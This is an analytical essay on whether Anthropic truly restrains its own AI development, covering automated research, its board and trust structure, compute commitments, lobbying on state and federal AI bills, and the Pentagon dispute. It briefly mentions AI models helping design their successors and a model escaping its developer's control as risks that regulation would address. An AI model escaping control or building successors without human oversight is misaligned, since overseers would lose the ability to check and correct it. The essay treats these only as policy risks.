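Automated research is the most serious item on the list, because a company whose models improve their successors could move faster than anyone can check. Amodei says that it would be dangerous for any company to let a model build its successor with no human understanding. He places today's practices on a broad spectrum that starts with mundane uses such as writing code to filter data. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing as making progress along that spectrum the core of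 its business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. The 26 percent figure does not show where on the spectrum the company would stop, which matters far more than whether it has started.

Amodei replied with his own list of choices that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal commercially and made AI safer. The best evidence for judging this claim is the company's handling of its Mythos-class models, which were more capable than anything it then sold. Anthropic withheld them from general release from February to June 2026. Four months without full sales of its best product is a real sacrifice in such a fast-moving market. The delay may also have been partly a matter of supply, because large models are expensive to run and Anthropic needs all the computing power it can get. And a company can still use a model for its own research while withholding it from customers,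 so such a delay can protect the public from misuse without slowing the race.

The strict biology filters cost Anthropic less. Amodei says the company adopted them after trials of whether its models help people make biological weapons gave worrying results, and after it had blocked possible attempts at misuse. The filters lose Anthropic some legitimate customers, which it has called a reasonable cost, but they also protect it from the scandal and lawsuits that would follow if Claude helped in an attack.

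Anthropic refuses to sell to companies based in China, giving up revenue that a company seeking only profit would take. But the refusal also keeps Claude away from developers who might learn from it, and it serves Anthropic's interest in keeping America, and therefore itself, ahead. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would slow down.

The largest sum on the list is a gift of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the price Anthropic later charged the public, they were worth about $70 billion. The gift is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company is only after money, but it is compatible with racing, because the fund is worth more if Anthropic wins.

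Amodei's list also includes Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were costly and does not regard any of them as a scheme, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The list makes it implausible that Anthropic is indifferent to safety, but it contains no case in which the company slowed its own research.

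### The November delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment while smaller-scale research continued. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse got better. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

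The AI Futures Project estimated how much these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay pushes back their arrival by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. The effect is this small largely because research continues during the delay, so staff can find better methods to use when the big run starts.

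The 14-day wait would have a larger effect. The forecasters expect it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait recurs with every new model, whereas the training delay happens once. The wait also acts directly on the feedback loop by temporarily keeping the newest model from being used to improve the next one.

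Those figures assume that Anthropic keeps the wait in place for as long as AI is taking over AI research, but so far it has promised only an experiment. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The forecasters estimate the resulting delays at about two months and three and a half to five months, on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. They stress that both numbers are medians of very wide ranges. They would prefer a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

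So the steps are small compared with the danger Amodei describes, but they still count against the strongest version of the charge. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the stock-market filing that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators but would not limit its pace unilaterally. A month later it did so, slightly, without an incident to force it. The announcement came ten days after the company had finished selling its shares. A critic can say that Amodei waited until the money was secured, and a defender can say that he risked frustrating his new shareholders almost immediately.

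### Who could make Anthropic hold back

Voluntary restraint lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to. The next safeguard would be someone who could impose it on them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, sets out who has that power.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law does not specify when directors must put safety ahead of profit, and it allows only stockholders, not the people who would suffer from a catastrophe, to sue to enforce the balance.

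Control over the directors depends on the class of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
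| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the founders alone choose the other three through the general vote. The founders' share of the vote loses its power after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the founders' company. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share is split in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

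On paper, then, the Trust could install directors who would halt a training run or dismiss Amodei, but it can't order either itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust has also been slow to use its power to appoint directors. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive broke ties.

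Existing trustees choose new ones. The four current trustees are a global health executive who chairs the Trust, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the trustees had to decide whether a model was too dangerous, they would depend heavily on what the company and its evaluators told them.

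Other people can also overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes how a supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' agreement. Before Anthropic went public, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. Mowshowitz reads the structure in the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule it.

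Defenders can reasonably prefer this to a veto for investors. Many Anthropic employees joined because of its safety practices, and they might refuse to help the founders remove a Trust that was doing its job. But they also own stock and work for the people the Trust might need to restrain. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same risk, and Anthropic also has a formal procedure for removing the Trust.

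Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, has argued that Anthropic's leaders have not earned this much trust and that its governance needs to bind them more tightly. The S-1 does little to address his concern. It makes holding back easier for the founders, because shareholders cannot vote them out for it, but it does much less to make them hold back if they don't want to.

### Investors and computing power

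*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes the arrangement as insulation from investor pressure, and the distribution of voting rights supports that description. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company after the share sale and Google 13.4 percent, but Zinner notes that their Class N shares carry no general voting rights. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders generally cannot change the outcome of any vote.

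Contracts are another source of pressure, which voting rights do not remove. The public offering raised a record $81.3 billion before the banks exercised their option to buy extra shares (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the sale at $83 a share, together with a private placement. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the two after costs.

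Zinner counts roughly $900 billion in commitments, more than seven times the money raised, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Five of the seven companies that bought shares privately already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts cover when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used those terms to push Anthropic to go faster. Suppliers would hardly need to, because Anthropic already has to keep growing to meet commitments this large.

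A critic would consider it decisive that Anthropic has promised to buy so much computing power that only faster growth can pay for it, and that it did so while warning that growth was becoming dangerous. A defender would say that safety research also needs the computing power, and that a company that falls behind loses both its models and its influence. Each founder also holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Even after that, each would keep a fortune that depends on the share price.

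The timing of the payments matters more than either reading suggests. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), so a year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion before other costs. The $117 billion is in addition to that, and Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it stopped training new ones. It could therefore afford a pause of several months, provided its customers did not leave for better models. Paying the other $830 billion or so depends on continued growth, which the many-year pause that the AI Futures Project has in mind would probably prevent.

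## The charge of regulatory capture and Anthropic's record on legislation

Legislation matters so much to the race to the top because customers are less likely to leave a company that pauses if the law holds back its rivals too. Amodei includes "advocating carefully for appropriate societal guardrails" in his theory of change. The idea is that a company shows that a safety practice is feasible, and legislators then require it of everyone. In the two-company game, fining every company that chooses fast more than 1 makes careful the better choice for a company whatever its rival does. A law also applies to developers that don't care about their reputation.

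Trying a rule voluntarily first can also improve the law, because a company can correct its own policy much more easily than a legislature can correct a statute. In June 2026, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fixed list of requirements can miss some of the largest risks while directing 95 percent of a company's compliance effort to things that hardly matter. Anthropic had seen this happen with its RSP.

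A company that tries the rules first also gets to suggest them, and it will naturally suggest ones it can accept. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation for its own benefit.

### The October 2025 dispute

The best-known version of the charge began with a speech by Jack Clark at a conference in Berkeley, California. Clark (2025) published the speech in *Import AI 431* on 13 October under the title "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and finds, when the light goes on, that they are real creatures. He said he was deeply afraid, partly because he could see AI systems beginning to help design their successors. He wanted the public to force companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers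 "air cover for more ambitious things".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

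Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that Anthropic preferred one national standard but could not wait for Congress, that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies, and that harming startups would make no sense when tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers.

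Sacks had left the post by August 2026, but the two men's positions had changed little. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei defended the company on X after an investor criticised it on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. In the argument that followed, Sacks warned that a regulator would leave models queuing for approval and handicap America against China.

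### What the capture argument predicts

Sacks's argument has a sound economic basis. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, evaluators and security staff whether it has a thousand customers or a million. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take a fifth of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but only 0.03 percent of Anthropic's at the $65 billion annual rate that Kahn reports for August. Fear of AI can also help Anthropic, because a buyer who thinks AI is dangerous has more reason to choose the supplier known for caution, and a worried official has more reason to ask that supplier what the law should require.

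The charge of regulatory capture could be true even if no one at Anthropic is lying, because people can sincerely fear AI and still support rules that happen to suit their employer. Clark and Amodei's fear is probably sincere, since they were writing about misbehaving AI in 2016, years before they had a company to protect.

If Anthropic wants to keep out small competitors, it should favour laws that cover them and resist exemptions. Other large AI companies should like the same laws, since these would protect them too. A company might also seek a different kind of capture, using a mild federal law to avoid stricter rules. It would then support duties it already meets, oppose strong enforcement and ask Congress to override state laws. Safety advocates mostly suspect Anthropic of this second aim.

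### The record in the states

The table covers the main fights of 2024 and 2025. Operations are the arithmetic steps used to train a model.

| Measure | What it would do | Who it covered | What Anthropic asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Require safety plans, a way to shut models down and yearly outside audits | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Less enforcement before any harm; no new state agency | Governor vetoed an amended version, September 2024 |
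| California SB 53 | Require published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Developers using over 10^26 operations; fullest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Passage, with an exemption for smaller companies | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Require published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | At first, developers spending over $100 million on training compute; in the final version, those above $500 million in revenue | Clark criticised its breadth and fines in June 2025; Anthropic backed the final version | Governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes |
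| Federal moratorium | Bar state AI laws for ten years | All states | Removal, and a federal transparency standard instead | Senate removed it 99–1, July 2025 |

SB 53's thresholds are strong evidence against Sacks's version of the charge. Anthropic says it proposed an early form of the law's $500 million exemption, which a company trying to burden startups would not do. Amodei overstates the point slightly when he says the law applies only to the very largest companies. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold still has some lighter duties, though few startups can afford to train one.

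Other large companies' behaviour also fits the theory badly. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, though they could have afforded to comply at least as easily as Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports a more recent disagreement between Anthropic and other large companies, over a Massachusetts proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Sacks could reply that Anthropic gains more from such rules than they do because it already follows many of these practices and sells itself on safety. But that would give Anthropic an advantage over Google and OpenAI, and would not explain the harm to startups that he complained about.

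Kahn grants that large companies usually find compliance easier, but he points out that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Large companies' advantage in compliance is therefore weak evidence of capture on its own. It would matter more if a law applied to companies too small to afford compliance, and Anthropic has mostly supported laws that do not apply to such companies.

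Safety advocates have a stronger complaint about how Anthropic used its influence over SB 1047. In July 2024 the company said it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted the bill to rely mainly on making companies liable for catastrophes, and to sharply limit what the state could do before one happened. Legislators accepted many of its requests. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it enthusiastically.

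Amodei defended this history in a post on X in early December 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries the full text in Chinese. He writes that the original bill had no chance of becoming law unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them hated it. He spent hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, talking to companies and drafting alternatives. He thinks he nearly persuaded the industry to soften its opposition, and he called the governor to repeat Anthropic's support.

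The veto makes his reading of the politics plausible, since a governor who rejected the softened bill would hardly have signed the stronger one. But Anthropic asked for a weaker bill partly because it wanted one. In his June essay, Amodei said he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because rules written so early might miss the real risks. Advocates who noticed this preference were not simply misunderstanding the politics.

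SB 53 raises a similar problem. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people its whistleblower rules protect. Neither shows that Anthropic asked for the changes. Amodei says that Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which was one source for the bill, and that the bill's sponsor made concessions to keep at least one other large company neutral. He also argues that the law made it possible to pursue stronger bills in five other states, and that Anthropic played a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

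The moratorium is the clearest case in Anthropic's favour. It would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal rule, so a company that wanted to avoid regulation had good reason to support it or at least stay quiet. Amodei attacked it in the *New York Times* in June 2025, while the administration he needed to work with supported it.

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political fund on the other side, had more than $125 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The donation reveals little about Anthropic's motive, because companies seeking regulatory capture also give money to politicians. The sum was also small for a company of Anthropic's size.

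### Asking for a power to block models

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed regulation that went well beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported until then. He wanted the federal government to treat frontier AI somewhat as it treats aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

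This reversed Anthropic's position of 2024, when it tried to limit what California could do before any harm occurred. Amodei says the risks had since become clear, especially after Claude Mythos Preview showed how capable models had become at hacking. Someone who suspects regulatory capture would point out that Anthropic had about 500 employees when it asked for lighter rules, and that investors valued it at $965 billion the month before it asked for stricter ones. Models became more capable and Anthropic grew over the same two years, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. The proposal's content is slightly better evidence, since the tests would apply only above a computing threshold and the power to block could be used against Anthropic's own most valuable products.

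*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic also asked Congress that month not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Four months later, a leak showed what Anthropic had been offering legislators in private.

### The leaked federal draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text, last edited on 29 September, that does not name the company. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and includes a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days.

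The power to block a model in Anthropic's leaked bill was much narrower than Amodei's essay had suggested. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which could suspend the model for 45 days at first. No other agency could suspend a model.

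The draft would also have overridden state laws on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, including the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Anthropic says it helped to pass all three. States would have kept their laws on subjects such as child safety and civil rights.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the representatives' bill would have overridden them for three years. But Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted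 that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it might do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin noted that the draft did not direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use, and argued that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

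Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft handles company security, escaped models and automated research better than FRONTIER does. His most damaging point is that under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Yet Anthropic expects AI to change faster than any legislature can act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft as a translation of the June proposal that left out some of what the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the thresholds for harm came from California law and that a power as great as halting a model needs safeguards against abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and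 he promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz answered that frontier AI can cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: making the draft look like a complete bill and overriding too much state law. He said he had not read the text, because Anthropic was not yet seriously trying to pass it. That makes a deliberate plan by Amodei less likely, but it is a poor defence of the company, because legislators who receive a bill from Anthropic will reasonably assume that Anthropic would accept it.

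He also gave a better argument for involving the courts. He wrote that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never develop a careful process and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge tends to be more rigorous. This could well be true, and it supports making the government give reasons. But it doesn't explain why the judge should be told to weigh the developer's losses but not the danger to the public.

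By then Amodei had moved closer to his critics. In his November essay, he said that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. They fit poorly with either kind of capture, since they would expose Anthropic to stricter state laws and to lawsuits. But they are only a few weeks old, and Anthropic has yet to show that it will defend them when a bill is close to passing. That may take some time, because Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside the company.

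### The Pentagon dispute

Companies that capture their regulators usually stay on good terms with the government. In July 2025, Anthropic began a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defence work.

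The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

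Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's terms at any point, and a company that cared only about winning favours from this administration probably would have. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will lose business and powerful friends over some principles. But it was about how a customer could use Claude, and a company can be stubborn about that while still seeking an advantage in safety law. Anthropic may also have expected a milder punishment, and its stand probably made it more appealing to some recruits and customers.

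The conflict may even have weakened Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim thinks the text clearly comes from a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. In June, the administration had also temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had good reason to fear that officials would abuse a power to block models. The draft's court process would make such abuse harder, but it would also slow down an official who was right about the danger.
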